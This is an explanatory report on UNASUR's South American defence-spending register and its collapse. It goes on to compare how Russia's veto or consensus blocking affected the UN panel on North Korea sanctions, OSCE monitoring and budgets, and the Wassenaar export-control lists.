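In a paper for the 2010 Conference of Defence Ministers of the Americas, Argentina complained that there was no complete official source on how much the region's countries spent on defence. The paper is on the website of RESDAL, a network of Latin American defence researchers. National budgets were hard to compare because they covered different fiscal years and treated police and pensions differently. Some spending also fell outside the ordinary budget. Chile, for example, paid for weapons partly from a levy on copper exports.

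Argentina and Chile had already tackled this problem between themselves. They had come close to war in 1978, and twenty years later they asked the UN's economic commission for Latin America, ECLAC, to design a common method for measuring military spending. ECLAC worked on the method from late 1999 to August 2001 and proposed three levels of measurement. The first covered the cost of running the armed forces, the second added military pensions, and the third also included the arms industry, research and military aid. ECLAC's later *Methodology for the comparison of military expenditures* (2005) examined whether other countries could use the method and what they would need to adapt.

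UNASUR took up the idea after another quarrel about Colombia. In 2009 Colombia was negotiating an agreement that would let American forces use seven of its bases, and was reluctant to show its neighbours the text. The presidents discussed the agreement on live television at a meeting in Bariloche, Argentina. According to Silva's *Metodologias de transparência militar*, defence ministers approved a set of confidence-building measures in May 2010, and in July Argentina, Chile and Peru presented a plan for measuring military spending.

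The choice of Argentina, Chile and Peru was deliberate. Argentina and Chile had relevant experience. Peru had long called for limits on arms because Chile was spending heavily on them, and the two countries also had an old border dispute. Involving both in the design made it harder for either to complain later that the other had written the rules.

Members agreed to count as defence spending all the resources that a state allocates to its external security, including foreign aid in money or in kind. This covers the armed forces and any other public body whose main job is to defend the country against outside threats. *Military Expenditures and the Armed Forces Actions in South America* (Pagliari, 2018) quotes the exclusions, which are the police, the gendarmerie, the coast guard and the cost of using soldiers for internal security.

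By 31 July each year, every government was to report on the previous year:

- what it spent on personnel, operations and maintenance, investment, and research
- which institution spent the money, such as the defence ministry, the army or the navy
- how much came from the ordinary budget and how much from elsewhere
- the amounts in local currency and in dollars

Governments reported their actual spending to the South American register. This is a better measure than the budgets many international sources rely on, because a finance ministry may cut a budget halfway through the year.

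The study centre still had to rely on each government's own account of how it had divided the money. Suppose an army costs $1 billion a year and spends 30 per cent of its effort patrolling cities. Its government should report $700 million as defence spending. If it claims that patrols take up half the army's effort, it can report $500 million without cutting its forces. The centre would have needed duty rosters and unit accounts to detect this. The problem was common, because in 2014, according to figures Pagliari cites, 94 per cent of the region's countries regularly used their armed forces for some kind of public security work.

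Money from outside the budget was no easier to trace. In 2009, for example, Russia agreed to lend Venezuela $2.2 billion for weapons. An outsider could learn of the loan from the news, but not when Venezuela drew on it or whether the payments appeared in its return. The council's 2010 measures included visits to military installations, but these were voluntary. Where no seller or lender held a matching record, outsiders had almost no way to check a return.

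### What the 126 billion dollars measured

The centre presented its first results in Quito in May 2012. It put the region's defence spending from 2006 to 2010 at $126 billion, with annual spending rising from $17.6 billion to $33.2 billion, the news agency MercoPress reported. The amounts in the last column below are calculated from the published shares.

| Country | Share of spending, 2006–2010 | Approximate amount |
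|---|---|---|
| Brazil | 43% | $54 billion |
| Colombia | 17% | $21 billion |
| Venezuela | 10.7% | $13.5 billion |
| Chile | 9% | $11 billion |
| Argentina | 8.3% | $10.5 billion |
| Ecuador | 4.5% | $5.7 billion |
| Peru | 4% | $5 billion |
| The other five members | 3.5% | $4.4 billion |

Spending grew over four yearly steps, so the average growth rate is

(33.2 ÷ 17.6)^(1/4) − 1 ≈ 0.17

or about 17 per cent a year. That looks like an arms race. Yet defence spending barely changed as a share of the region's output. It was 0.90 per cent in 2006, dipped to 0.86, peaked at 0.95 in 2009 and ended at 0.93, for an average of 0.91 per cent.

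Both sets of figures can be right because the region's output, measured in dollars, also rose by more than 80 per cent. Some of this was real growth during a commodity price boom, and some came from stronger currencies. A dollar bought about 2.18 Brazilian reais in 2006 but only 1.76 in 2010, so a budget of 100 million reais was worth $46 million in 2006 and $57 million in 2010. Prices in Brazil also rose by about a fifth over these years. If Brazil's military budget had only kept pace with inflation, it would have grown by about half in dollars, or more than 10 per cent a year.

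A series from SIPRI, the Stockholm institute, removes most of this distortion by stating every year's spending in 2008 prices and exchange rates. In the version reproduced by the website Rebelión, South American spending rose from $45.2 billion in 2006 to $53.0 billion in 2009. This increase of about 5.4 per cent a year is a much better guide to how fast the region's armed forces were gaining resources. SIPRI's totals are also far higher than the register's, partly because SIPRI counts pensions and some paramilitary forces.

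The same distortion appeared in reverse in 2015, when regional spending fell by more than 14 per cent in dollars. Pagliari suggests causes including economic crisis, political turmoil in Brazil and Venezuela, and the demobilization of the FARC. But exchange rates may explain most of the fall. The Brazilian real lost about 29 per cent of its dollar value that year. If Brazil still accounted for 43 per cent of the total, this alone would have reduced the regional figure by about 12 per cent.

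The study centre concluded that its first results showed neither an arms race nor a militarization of the region. It pointed to the stable share of output spent on defence, which is a weak argument because a country whose economy doubles can double its army without changing that share. The breakdown by type of spending is more convincing. Personnel accounted for 58.7 per cent, operations for 23.5 per cent, investment for 17.3 per cent and research for 0.5 per cent. Less than half of the investment went on weapons systems, which therefore made up about 8 per cent of all reported spending, or some $10 billion for twelve countries over five years.

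A regional total could still hide an arms race between two neighbours. Chile and Peru together accounted for 13 per cent of the spending. If they also bought 13 per cent of the weapons, and both doubled their purchases while the other countries' purchases stayed the same, the regional figure for weapons would rise by only 13 per cent. A Peruvian officer worried about Chile would have wanted to see Chile's weapons spending on its own.

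### Two figures for Peru

An independent estimate for Peru shows how much spending figures depend on definitions. In RESDAL's collection of Latin American defence budgets for the same five years, Peru's rose from $1.09 billion in 2006 to $2.07 billion in 2010 and totalled $7.5 billion. Peru's 4 per cent share in the register amounts to about $5 billion, so RESDAL's figure is about 50 per cent higher.

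RESDAL and the register count different things, so the $2.5 billion difference doesn't mean that Peru hid the money. RESDAL's personnel figures include retirement pay and pensions, whereas the register's heading covers the pay of serving staff. RESDAL also uses the amount the government budgeted, while the register uses the amount it spent. Pensions probably account for most of the difference, but nobody can calculate the exact breakdown without Peru's own return.

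The gap also varies by country. For Venezuela, RESDAL's total is $14.5 billion, only about 8 per cent above the register's. For Colombia and Chile, MercoPress quoted figures from the CIA's *World Factbook* of 3.4 and 2.7 per cent of output, nearly twice what the register gave for 2010. Colombia's police come under its defence ministry, so a source that counts the whole ministry will produce a much higher number.

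Anyone who mixes sources can therefore find a military imbalance where none exists. According to the register, Peru spent less on defence than its neighbour Ecuador. But an Ecuadorian newspaper that took Ecuador's $5.7 billion from the register and Peru's $7.5 billion from RESDAL would have reported that Peru was outspending Ecuador by almost a third. A common definition prevents such false alarms, even if each government does its own counting.

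Exchange rates can also distort RESDAL's figures, which show Venezuela's defence budget falling by 40 per cent in 2010. Venezuela devalued the bolívar that January, halving its official dollar value for many transactions, so much of the fall probably reflects the conversion to dollars rather than a cut in spending.

### "Pending authorization"

Saint-Pierre and Palacios Junior attended the presentation of the national returns in Quito as invited speakers, and a helpful member of the secretariat gave them a copy of the data. Other readers had to rely on the council's website, which was often out of service and at one point lost its address because nobody had paid for it. The site offered a preliminary report on the whole region, but the reports on individual countries were hard to reach or marked "pending authorization".

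The two researchers blame poor communication more than secrecy. The lapsed web address supports this view, since a government trying to hide information would have chosen a less embarrassing method. But the national reports also had to be authorized, and the delay affected the information that neighbours and journalists most needed. Magalhães, Silva and Feliciano (2017) point out in *Construção de confiança e transparência militar na UNASUL* that states with security problems on their borders were reluctant to reveal more. Six years after the first presentation, Pagliari still could not use the register to examine the balance between rival countries because its breakdowns combined the figures for all twelve.

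Careful readers of the returns can also run into trouble with definitions. Saint-Pierre and Palacios Junior noted that personnel and social charges made up 75.3 per cent of Brazil's 2011 budget, according to its defence white paper. As Brazil accounted for 44 per cent of regional spending by their figures, they asked whether it was raising the regional average of 59 per cent. If the two percentages were comparable, the other eleven countries would have spent only about 46 per cent on personnel. But the Brazilian figure includes pensions, which the researchers themselves stress weigh heavily on the budget, so the comparison exaggerates the difference between Brazil and its neighbours.

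They found little new in the council's methods, which followed earlier work by the UN, the OAS and ECLAC. Officials were more enthusiastic. A UN disarmament representative in Quito said the exercise showed a degree of transparency unseen in any other region. That was overstated, since European states had been exchanging military budgets since the early 1990s. The South American achievement was to get twelve governments to use one definition of military spending and to report money already spent.

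The register came out slowly, however. Pagliari dates the finished edition for 2006 to 2010 to December 2014. The figures for 2011 to 2013 followed in May 2016, and an edition covering 2006 to 2015 came out in January 2017. That edition, apparently the last, put the region's spending over the decade at $337 billion, or 0.98 per cent of output. A government could use such figures to study trends, but it would have learned of a neighbour's sudden build-up years earlier from other sources.

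### What the council did in a crisis

UNASUR handled crises fairly well, but mostly through its presidents. When deadly clashes broke out in Bolivia in September 2008, before the defence council existed, the presidents met within days and backed the elected government. The presidents of Colombia and Ecuador had shaken hands a week after the Angostura raid at a summit of another group, the Rio Group, so the council cannot be credited with calming that dispute either. Magalhães and colleagues do credit UNASUR with keeping it from escalating again before the two countries began to restore relations in September 2009.

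The dispute over the American bases led members to start questioning one another about their arms purchases and military agreements. At Bariloche, the other presidents pressed Colombia for guarantees. Members then asked Brazil about the submarines and helicopters it was buying from France, and Venezuela about its Russian fighters and rifles. Magalhães and colleagues report that Brazil, Colombia, Venezuela and other members disclosed details of their military agreements. Colombia's constitutional court, not UNASUR, stopped the agreement on the bases, because the government had not first submitted it to Congress.

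In July 2010 Colombia and Venezuela broke off relations over accusations that Venezuela was sheltering guerrillas. Néstor Kirchner, a former president of Argentina who had just become UNASUR's first secretary general, helped bring the two presidents together, and they restored relations in August. He could do this because he knew both men and because UNASUR's members had agreed on his appointment.

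Costa Vaz and colleagues judge that by 2017 the defence council had never faced a real test of its own. It was good at routine cooperation. By 2014 its members had set up the study centre and a defence school, and Brazil was running a ten-week course in Rio de Janeiro for civilians and officers from all twelve countries. The study centre published a comparison of how each country organized its armed forces and ministries. Plans for a joint training aircraft and a drone failed. The courses and the common definition had modest aims, but few people expected even that when the council began, because South American governments had previously discussed defence together mainly in meetings that included the United States.

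### An empty chair in Quito

The council began to lose momentum around 2014, when Brazil entered a deep economic and political crisis. Argentina elected Mauricio Macri in late 2015, and Michel Temer replaced Dilma Rousseff in Brazil in 2016. Both new presidents were well to the right of the leaders who had built UNASUR. Venezuela's economy was collapsing, and its president, Nicolás Maduro, was stripping the elected parliament of its powers. In August 2017 Argentina, Brazil, Chile, Colombia, Paraguay and Peru joined other governments in the Lima Group, which condemned Maduro, while Bolivia continued to support him.

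UNASUR had been without a secretary general since January 2017. Argentina proposed José Octavio Bordón, a diplomat and former politician, but Venezuela and Bolivia opposed him, and the appointment needed consensus. In April 2018 the six South American countries that had helped found the Lima Group suspended their participation in UNASUR indefinitely, citing the deadlock over the post. Together they accounted for more than 80 per cent of the defence spending in the first register.

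Rodrigues and Santos report that in July the official who had been running the secretariat resigned and Ecuador asked for the return of the headquarters building in Quito. In August Colombia's new president, Iván Duque, announced that his country was leaving UNASUR for good. Ecuador, Argentina, Brazil, Chile and Paraguay followed in 2019 and Uruguay in 2020. The defence council had no treaty or budget of its own, so it stopped operating too.

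Duque and Chile's president, Sebastián Piñera, promoted a replacement called PROSUR, the Forum for the Progress and Integration of South America. Eight governments launched it in Santiago in March 2019 and excluded Venezuela. Its founders wanted it to work without a treaty or a large secretariat. They included defence among its subjects, but PROSUR is not known to have continued the spending register. It also depended on presidents at least as much as UNASUR had. When Gabriel Boric succeeded Piñera in 2022, Chile suspended its participation.

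Lula returned to power in Brazil in January 2023 and tried to revive UNASUR. Brazil and Argentina rejoined that spring, and in May he invited South America's leaders to Brasília. They agreed to set up a contact group of foreign ministers but not to restore the old organization. Uruguay's president, Luis Lacalle Pou, saw no need for more institutions. He and Chile's Gabriel Boric also publicly objected when Lula played down the abuses in Venezuela. Argentina then elected Javier Milei, who had little sympathy for the project. UNASUR still exists legally because Bolivia, Guyana, Suriname and Venezuela never left, but neither the defence council nor its register is known to have resumed work.

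### Which explanation fits best?

The consensus rule made the split in UNASUR more damaging but did not create it. The rule let two governments keep the top post empty, but the members had also agreed by consensus on Kirchner, the study centre and a definition of defence spending. A majority vote could have given Bordón the job in 2017. Venezuela and Bolivia might then have been the ones to withdraw, leaving UNASUR with ten members and most of its money, but only one side of the region's main dispute.

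The council's small staff is a less persuasive explanation for its collapse. The lapsed website suggests that the council was short of administrators, and a larger secretariat might have lobbied for its own survival. But it would still have depended on salaries from governments that had stopped taking part and on a building that Ecuador wanted back.

Many accounts stress the council's dependence on presidents. Lula, Kirchner and Venezuela's Hugo Chávez had personally promoted regional cooperation, and by 2013 all three were dead or out of office. Rodrigues and Santos cite the view of some senior Brazilian officers that the council was a left-wing government's daydream and would not outlast it. The officers were nearly right, but the technical work continued for a while after the change of presidents. The centre published two editions of the register in 2016 and 2017, after Macri had taken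 office.

Costa Vaz and colleagues focus mainly on Brazil. They argue that defence cooperation is easiest in a region with one dominant state, because the other states cannot hope to balance against it and gain more by working with it. In 2007 Brazil's economy was larger than those of all the other members combined. The crisis that began in 2014 then weakened Brazil and turned its attention inwards. This explains better than the other accounts why the council slowed down before the quarrel over the secretary general. It is weaker on why UNASUR broke up, since Brazil still produced about half of South America's output in 2018 and had lost interest more than power.

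Vitelli and Milani, in *Regionalismo sudamericano en tiempos de redefiniciones*, look for the causes inside member states. Argentina and Brazil had promoted a council that dealt only with external defence, partly to resist American pressure to use soldiers against crime. Both later gave their armed forces a larger domestic role. This helps explain why the council never developed a common defence policy, but not why the register ended, since members needed only a shared definition to maintain it and didn't have to agree on what their armies should do.

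The dispute over Venezuela still best explains when and how the collapse happened. The six governments that suspended their participation complained about the vacant post, not about the defence council or its figures. Brazil's loss of interest mattered because it left nobody with both the influence and the desire to find a compromise candidate. Judging by the statistical studies, UNASUR was also unlikely to survive, because its members' positions had moved far apart and those that left were all founders.

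Argentina and Brazil have kept another joint security body, the Brazilian-Argentine Agency for Accounting and Control of Nuclear Materials, running through the same changes of government. They set it up in 1991, and it inspects both countries' nuclear plants. Neither Venezuela's troubles nor the end of UNASUR gave them a reason to close it. Because the agency has its own treaty, Argentina and Brazil could leave UNASUR in 2019 and keep it, but they could not stay in the defence council. The comparison does not isolate the effect of legal independence, because the agency also has inspectors, only two members and a close working relationship with the IAEA.

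## Three disputes and their outcomes: the North Korea panel, the OSCE and the Wassenaar Arrangement

When Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, it could block important decisions in three bodies that Ukraine's supporters also relied on. One was a UN panel that investigated breaches of the sanctions on North Korea. Another was the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE), a 57-member forum that had several hundred monitors in Ukraine. The third was the Wassenaar Arrangement, in which 42 governments agree on lists of the arms and dual-use goods that need an export licence. By early December 2026 the panel no longer existed, and the OSCE had a smaller budget and no agreed chair for 2027. The Wassenaar Arrangement was still updating its lists, but they left out several technologies that its Western members most wanted to control.

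### Investigating a country from outside

The UN Security Council adopted ten sanctions resolutions against North Korea between 2006 and 2017. A committee of all 15 Council members oversees the sanctions and decides by consensus. In 2009 the Council created a Panel of Experts to investigate breaches for the committee. From 2013 the panel had eight experts, one from each of the Council's five permanent members, one each from Japan and South Korea, and one from another region. The UN Secretary-General appointed them, and they were supposed to work independently of their governments.

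The experts could not investigate inside North Korea, but sanctions breaches leave evidence elsewhere because goods, money and workers cross borders. In July 2013, for example, Panama stopped a North Korean ship and found two MiG-21 fighters and missile parts from Cuba under about 10,000 tonnes of sugar. The panel's experts went to Panama and examined the cargo and the ship's papers. They also used ship-tracking signals, company registers, satellite images and intelligence from governments.

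In April 2024 three experts travelled to Ukraine to examine a missile that had hit Kharkiv in January. They identified it as a North Korean Hwasong-11, according to press reports cited in *Unlawful Military Cooperation including Arms Transfers between North Korea and Russia* (2025). That report is by the MSMT, a group of governments that later took over the panel's task. Conflict Armament Research, a British organization, had reached the same conclusion from details such as the bolt pattern and Korean lettering. On another missile it found the number 113, which probably stands for 2024 in the North Korean calendar. Such wreckage is strong evidence that North Korea transferred missiles, but not of how many.

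The panel submitted its reports to the sanctions committee before publication, so Council members could hold them up. China blocked publication of the 2011 report. In 2018 Russia held up a report that described Russian breaches. The United States accused the experts of changing the text under Russian pressure and then blocked the new version. 38 North's *The New Face of North Korean Sanctions Monitoring* explains that Russia and China used their seats on the panel and their veto in the committee to keep breaches by their own companies out of UN reports. Even so, the panel's last report, in March 2024, included 30 paragraphs on arms transfers between North Korea and Russia.

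### One vote against renewal

The Council had to renew the panel's mandate every year. On 28 March 2024 thirteen members voted for renewal and China abstained, but Russia vetoed it, and the mandate expired on 30 April. The sanctions stayed in force because they have no expiry date. To lift them, Russia would need a new resolution, which the United States, Britain or France could veto. The committee also still exists, although Security Council Report's *DPRK (North Korea)* (2026) notes that it had no chair in August 2026 because Council members could not agree on that year's committee chairs.

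Russia argued that the panel had stopped doing its job, and that the sanctions were outdated and a heavy burden on ordinary North Koreans. It wanted the Council to review the sanctions every year, and China supported this. Several other members accused Russia of protecting its own arms purchases. The timing supports their accusation, because the Council renewed the panel unanimously in March 2023, North Korean shells began to reach Russia that autumn, and Russia vetoed the next renewal. The complaint about the sanctions was older than the arms trade, since China had circulated a proposal to ease them in October 2021, but Russia could have pressed for a review without closing the panel.

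### Eleven governments start again

In October 2024 eleven governments set up the Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team (MSMT) to continue the panel's work outside the UN. They were Australia, Britain, Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the Netherlands, New Zealand, South Korea and the United States. The panel usually reported twice a year on the sanctions as a whole, but the MSMT covers one subject at a time. It published a report on North Korea's military cooperation with Russia in May 2025, one on cyber theft and IT workers in October 2025, and one on labourers abroad in September 2026.

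Russia could no longer delay or edit the findings about itself. According to the first report of the Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team (MSMT), North Korea sent Russia up to 9 million artillery and rocket rounds in 49 shipments in 2024, and also sent at least 100 ballistic missiles and more than 11,000 soldiers. Both countries had publicly acknowledged the soldiers in April 2025. The report attributes most of the other claims to "an MSMT participating state", so readers can't tell which government made them or how it got the information.

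Outsiders can check a few of these figures. The Open Source Centre, a British non-profit, estimated that Russian ships carried 4.2 to 5.8 million rounds between August 2023 and March 2025. That is fewer rounds over a longer period, although the estimate covered only two calibres. According to Security Council Report, the centre published a new estimate in March 2026 of 8 to 11 million rounds since mid-2023. Governments and independent researchers agree that the trade was very large, but the figure for any one year is still uncertain by millions of rounds.

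The MSMT's report on labourers, *The DPRK’s Use of Overseas Labour to Violate and Evade UN Sanctions* (2026), estimates that North Korea has between 35,600 and 101,280 workers in at least 17 countries and that they earned $450 million to $800 million in 2025. The highest estimate of the number of workers is nearly three times the lowest, but The Korea Times' *N. Korea denounces sanctions report as 'illegal,' calls overseas labor 'legitimate'* (2026) gave only a single figure, "around 100,000". The earnings are also hard to derive from the number of workers. At the average wage given for Russia, $7,500 a year, 35,600 workers would earn only $267 million. About 1,600 IT workers earning $10,000 a month, the highest pay the MSMT gives for them, would make up the difference between that and the lower estimate of $450 million.

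The MSMT tried to recover some of the fairness of a UN procedure by warning 35 countries before publication and printing the replies that contained new information. This probably helps most with governments that did not know about the workers or are willing to send them home. But according to the report's estimates, more than 98 per cent of the workers are in China and Russia, and neither country belongs to the team.

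### Objections to the new team

Hou (2026) reports in *North Korea denounces MSMT as ‘ghost group’ over its overseas labor findings* that North Korea calls the MSMT a "ghost group" backed by the United States. Its foreign ministry said that sending workers abroad was a right under its treaties with other countries and that no third party could investigate it. The ministry thus disputed the law rather than the presence of the workers. Its diplomats in New York had responded differently to the report on cyber theft, calling it "a fabricated story based on imagination", according to the Hong Kong newspaper The Standard. They also objected that the team had been formed outside the UN, but this objection carries little weight because North Korea also rejects the UN's own sanctions.

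Russia and China blame the United States and its allies for the tension in Korea and want to ease the sanctions. 38 North expected both to dismiss the MSMT as a tool of Western interests, since Russia had already said the same of the panel it sat on. Doubts among less involved governments are more damaging. Security Council Report says some Council members seem to feel the MSMT lacks the authority of a body with a UN mandate. 38 North predicts that neutral governments will ignore its requests for information, but that multinational companies will pay attention because they could lose access to Western banks.

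38 North also warned that members might go easy on China to protect their trade, and that President Trump might lose interest. Neither has clearly happened so far. The third report places most of the workers in China. In October 2026 the eleven governments and the European Union jointly welcomed new American, Australian and EU sanctions over North Korea's cyber activities and workers abroad, according to The Korea Times' *N. Korea slams multination statement backing anti-Pyongyang sanctions as 'strategic failure'* (2026). The findings have therefore gone to governments that can act on them without the UN.

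In the *Joint Statement of the Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team (MSMT)*, published by Britain's foreign ministry, the team's members urge the Security Council to restore the panel with its former strength and structure. That would mean restoring the Russian and Chinese seats too.

A hostile member can make a panel's findings more convincing. 38 North quotes the view that Russian and Chinese experts' challenges to the panel's evidence were often inconvenient but strengthened whatever the panel finally agreed. To illustrate with invented percentages, suppose a neutral government thinks an accusation is as likely to be true as false. If a group of like-minded accusers would publish 95 per cent of true accusations and 30 per cent of false ones, publication raises the chance that this one is true to 76 per cent. If a mixed panel would publish only 50 per cent of true accusations but just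 2 per cent of false ones, publication raises the chance to 96 per cent. The eleven governments gave up this advantage. They can publish more findings, but each one does less to persuade a neutral government.

### How the monitors left Ukraine

In March 2014, after Russian forces took Crimea, all 57 OSCE members agreed to send a Special Monitoring Mission to Ukraine at Ukraine's request. Unarmed civilians patrolled the country, operated cameras and drones near the front line in the east, and published daily reports on ceasefire violations. Ukraine's consent gave them far better access than an assessment body has, although armed groups backed by Russia often turned patrols back. In the week before Russia's full-scale invasion in 2022, the monitors recorded more than 1,500 violations in a single day. They counted explosions but usually did not say who was responsible.

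The OSCE's members had to renew its monitoring mission in Ukraine by consensus every year. In March 2022 Russia refused, and the mandate ended on the 31st. By then the OSCE had evacuated its international monitors and there was no longer a ceasefire to watch, so the mission could have done little in the following months even with a mandate. Russia's refusal mattered more in the longer term, because the OSCE could not send the monitors back without Russian agreement.

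Other members then paid for projects in Ukraine outside the regular budget. Ukraine's mission in Vienna puts this spending at about €10 million a year. Russia cannot stop these projects by blocking the budget. They provide practical help but do not replace the daily record of who could see what along the front.

### Ten states can send experts

The OSCE has one form of investigation that does not depend on consensus, the Moscow Mechanism, which its members adopted in 1991 to deal with human rights problems. A government that sees a particularly serious threat to human rights commitments in another member state can send up to three experts if nine other governments support it, so ten of the 57 members are enough. The state under investigation may choose one of the experts and reply to the report, but it cannot stop the investigation by refusing to take part.

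In July 2022, 38 states used this procedure to examine repression inside Russia. Russia did not cooperate, so the expert, the German law professor Angelika Nussberger, could not investigate there. She published her report that September, working largely from Russian laws, court cases and information from Russian civil society. This subject could be studied well from outside Russia because a government has to publish the laws it wants people to obey, but how guards treated prisoners would have been much harder to establish.

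Three other experts had reported on the war in Ukraine on 13 April 2022, less than two weeks after the monitors' mandate ended. Ukraine had invited them, with the support of 45 states. They found clear patterns of violations of the laws of war by Russian forces and some violations by Ukraine, mainly in its treatment of prisoners. Russia had declined to work with them and considered the mechanism outdated.

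The Moscow Mechanism gives Russia no veto over publication or renewal, the two points where the North Korea panel was vulnerable. It has no expiry date, so Russia would need the agreement of all the other members to abolish it. But it covers only human rights and, as the experts have interpreted it, the conduct of war, so ten states cannot use it to examine another member's weapons. Each use also produces a study based on a few weeks' work, whereas the mission in Ukraine had watched the same places for eight years.

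### Five years without a budget

The OSCE also needs consensus to adopt its annual budget. It adopted one for 2021 and then none until March 2026. Until then it operated on monthly allowances at the 2021 level, according to Vindobona's *Agreement Reached Just Before the Summit* (2026). Inflation reduced their value, and managers could not plan far ahead, but the organization still paid its staff and kept its field missions open.

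Russia was the main obstacle for most of this time. Vindobona's *OSCE Ends Five-Year Budget Deadlock Under Swiss Leadership* (2026) reported that Russia accused the OSCE of becoming an instrument of the West and particularly disliked its work on elections and human rights. But in December 2025 the United States also threatened to reconsider its participation. Swissinfo's *La OSCE supera un bloqueo de cuatro años* (2026) reported that the United States wanted to cut the OSCE's annual spending by at least €15 million.

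Members finally agreed on a budget of €123.1 million, about €15 million less than in 2021, so the United States got the cut it had asked for. More than 100 of about 2,000 employees had to leave. Prices in the euro area had risen by roughly a fifth since 2021, so the OSCE could buy about a quarter less than five years earlier. Russia still owed the OSCE almost €22 million at the end of 2025.

On 27 November 2026 the members agreed on almost the same amount for 2027, together with a temporary pay freeze. Russia's representative, Dmitry Polyansky, said in TASS's *OSCE Permanent Council adopts 2027 budget* (2026) that Russia had joined the consensus because the drafters took account of its comments. Spending on the human rights institutions that Russia criticizes would stay at the 2026 level. The deadlock ended after both governments that had held out could point to a gain.

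The members then failed to agree on who would lead them. A different country chairs the OSCE each year, and its foreign minister directs much of the organization's political work. Armenia, Austria, Azerbaijan, Cyprus, Georgia and Norway offered to serve. ABC Color's *La OSCE abre su consejo ministerial con dudas* (2026) reports that Russia routinely blocks NATO members, which rules out Norway, while Turkey opposes Cyprus and the European Union opposes Georgia. Switzerland, the chair for 2026, proposed choosing the chairs for several years at once, starting with Azerbaijan in 2027, so that each side would have to accept a candidate it disliked in exchange for one it preferred.

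Foreign ministers had not accepted the package when they met in Lugano on 3 December. Neither the American secretary of state nor the Russian foreign minister attended. Ignazio Cassis, the Swiss foreign minister, warned that without a chair the OSCE would be paralysed and have to enter "a sort of transitional operating mode", according to Report's *OSCE chairmanship deadlock threatens organization's future, Cassis says* (2026). UNASUR had broken up after a similar quarrel over a vacant post. Unlike in that case, no government has so far left the OSCE, although the United States has threatened to.

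### What Russia could freeze on the export lists

The Wassenaar Arrangement began in 1996 as the successor to COCOM, a Cold War committee through which Western states kept military technology from the Soviet bloc. The new arrangement admitted former opponents, including Russia. Its members tell each other about arms sales and licences they have refused. Their technical experts review two lists, one of weapons and one of dual-use goods, and the members adopt any changes by consensus, usually each December. Brockmann and Héau explain in *The multilateral export control regimes* that the lists are only politically binding, so each government has to put them into its own law.

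To add a technology, the experts have to turn a judgement about its military value into a number that a customs officer can use. A recent EU entry on computer chips shows how this works. Chips with a "total processing performance", a measure of peak computing power, of 6,000 or more already needed a licence. The new entry covers less powerful chips designed for data centres if their score is at least 1,600 and their performance density is at least 5.92:

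performance density = total processing performance ÷ chip area in square millimetres

A data-centre chip with a performance score of 2,400 and an area of 400 square millimetres has a density of 6.0, so its exporter needs a licence. If a chip with the same score measures 500 square millimetres, its density is 4.8 and the entry does not apply. Products keep improving, so thresholds like these go out of date within a few years. A government that can block changes to the lists can therefore weaken them without removing any items.

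The invasion of Ukraine slowed the updates but did not end them. Brockmann and Héau found that all four main export control groups, including Wassenaar, adopted at least limited changes in 2023. The Wassenaar Arrangement's *Statement Issued by the Plenary Chair on 2024 Outcomes* (2024) describes the lists as "updated and improved", but the European Commission (2025) wrote that Russia's behaviour had restricted the number of changes. SIPRI's *Dual-use and arms trade controls* reports that in 2025 a Russian veto prevented agreement on several additions, while smaller updates continued.

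The changes that did pass were mostly minor or made exports easier. According to the Wassenaar Arrangement's *Statement Issued by the Plenary Chair on 2025 Outcomes* (2025), members revised the entries for lasers, cameras, parachutes and seabed surveying equipment. They also stopped controlling some temperature sensors and underwater lights, which no longer had any military significance. The blocked additions seem to have included quantum computers and advanced chips, since Western governments later controlled these on their own. Outsiders cannot reconstruct the full list of blocked proposals, because members negotiate in private and their public statements leave out disagreements.

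### The same controls by another route

Governments that wanted the new controls began to adopt them nationally. Spain did so in 2023, and France, Britain, Canada and the United States followed in 2024 with controls on quantum computers and some chip technology. The United States gave other countries an incentive to join by letting exporters send many of the newly listed goods without a licence to countries that had introduced equivalent controls.

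The European Union could change its common list only to reflect commitments that its member states had accepted under treaties or in the international export control groups, and Russia was blocking such commitments in Wassenaar. In May 2025 the member states told the Commission that they had all accepted further commitments, "also as members of the Wassenaar Arrangement". The Commission then added the items as EU-only entries. WorldECR's *EU moves to consolidate export control powers after Russia blocks multilateral agreements* (2025) cites a European Parliament briefing that describes this as a way of sidestepping Russia's veto.

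The member states repeated the procedure in April 2026. National Law Review's *EU export control list update* (2026) describes the resulting list, which took effect on 20 November and added the data-centre chips and several kinds of chipmaking equipment. The update also put into EU law the changes that the international groups had managed to agree on, which mostly loosened controls on industrial goods. For example, a common type of industrial laser now needs a licence only above 2 kilowatts, up from 1.

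Twenty-six of Wassenaar's 42 members belong to the EU. With the United States, Britain, Japan and a few others, they make most of the advanced equipment in question, so their controls can have a considerable effect without Russia. But India, Turkey, South Africa and Mexico are also members, and they are not committed to copying entries that the whole group did not adopt. The controls also began on different dates in different countries, which gave buyers time to look for a supplier not yet covered.

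The blocked meetings were still useful. According to SIPRI, states adopted controls on items that members had already proposed and discussed within Wassenaar. The technical experts had largely defined the goods and set the thresholds before Russia objected. Some American researchers and former officials have called for a new export control group without Russia, but SIPRI saw no significant effort in 2025 to dismantle the existing ones. The members planned to meet again in Vienna in December 2026, and Russia and Ukraine were both still listed as participants.

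### What happens if nobody agrees

| | UN panel on North Korea | OSCE | Wassenaar Arrangement |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Rule that allowed obstruction** | A permanent member's veto over annual renewal | Consensus on missions, budgets and the chair | Consensus on changes to the lists |
| **What stopped** | The panel and its UN reports | Monitoring in Ukraine; normal budgets from 2022 to 2025 | Several additions, apparently including quantum computers and advanced chips |
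| **What continued** | The sanctions and the committee | The secretariat, election observation and other field missions | Information exchange, technical talks and minor updates |
| **What members built instead** | The eleven-government MSMT | Projects paid for by donors; expert missions under the existing Moscow Mechanism | Matching national and EU controls |

A single member's refusal did the most damage where a mandate had an expiry date. The OSCE provides the best comparison, because its mission in Ukraine and its secretariat answered to the same member states under the same consensus rule, and both faced Russian opposition in 2022. The mission needed a new decision to continue after 31 March, did not get one, and closed. The secretariat had no newly agreed budget either, but it survived because it could keep spending at the previous level. The comparison is imperfect, since the war had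 already driven the monitors out and Russia had more reason to want the mission gone than the secretariat.

Russia had ended missions before by blocking their renewal. It refused to extend an OSCE mission in Georgia at the end of 2008 and vetoed the renewal of a UN observer mission there in June 2009. In August 2023 it vetoed the renewal of the UN sanctions on Mali. Unlike the sanctions on North Korea, those on Mali had an expiry date, so they ended together with the panel that monitored them.

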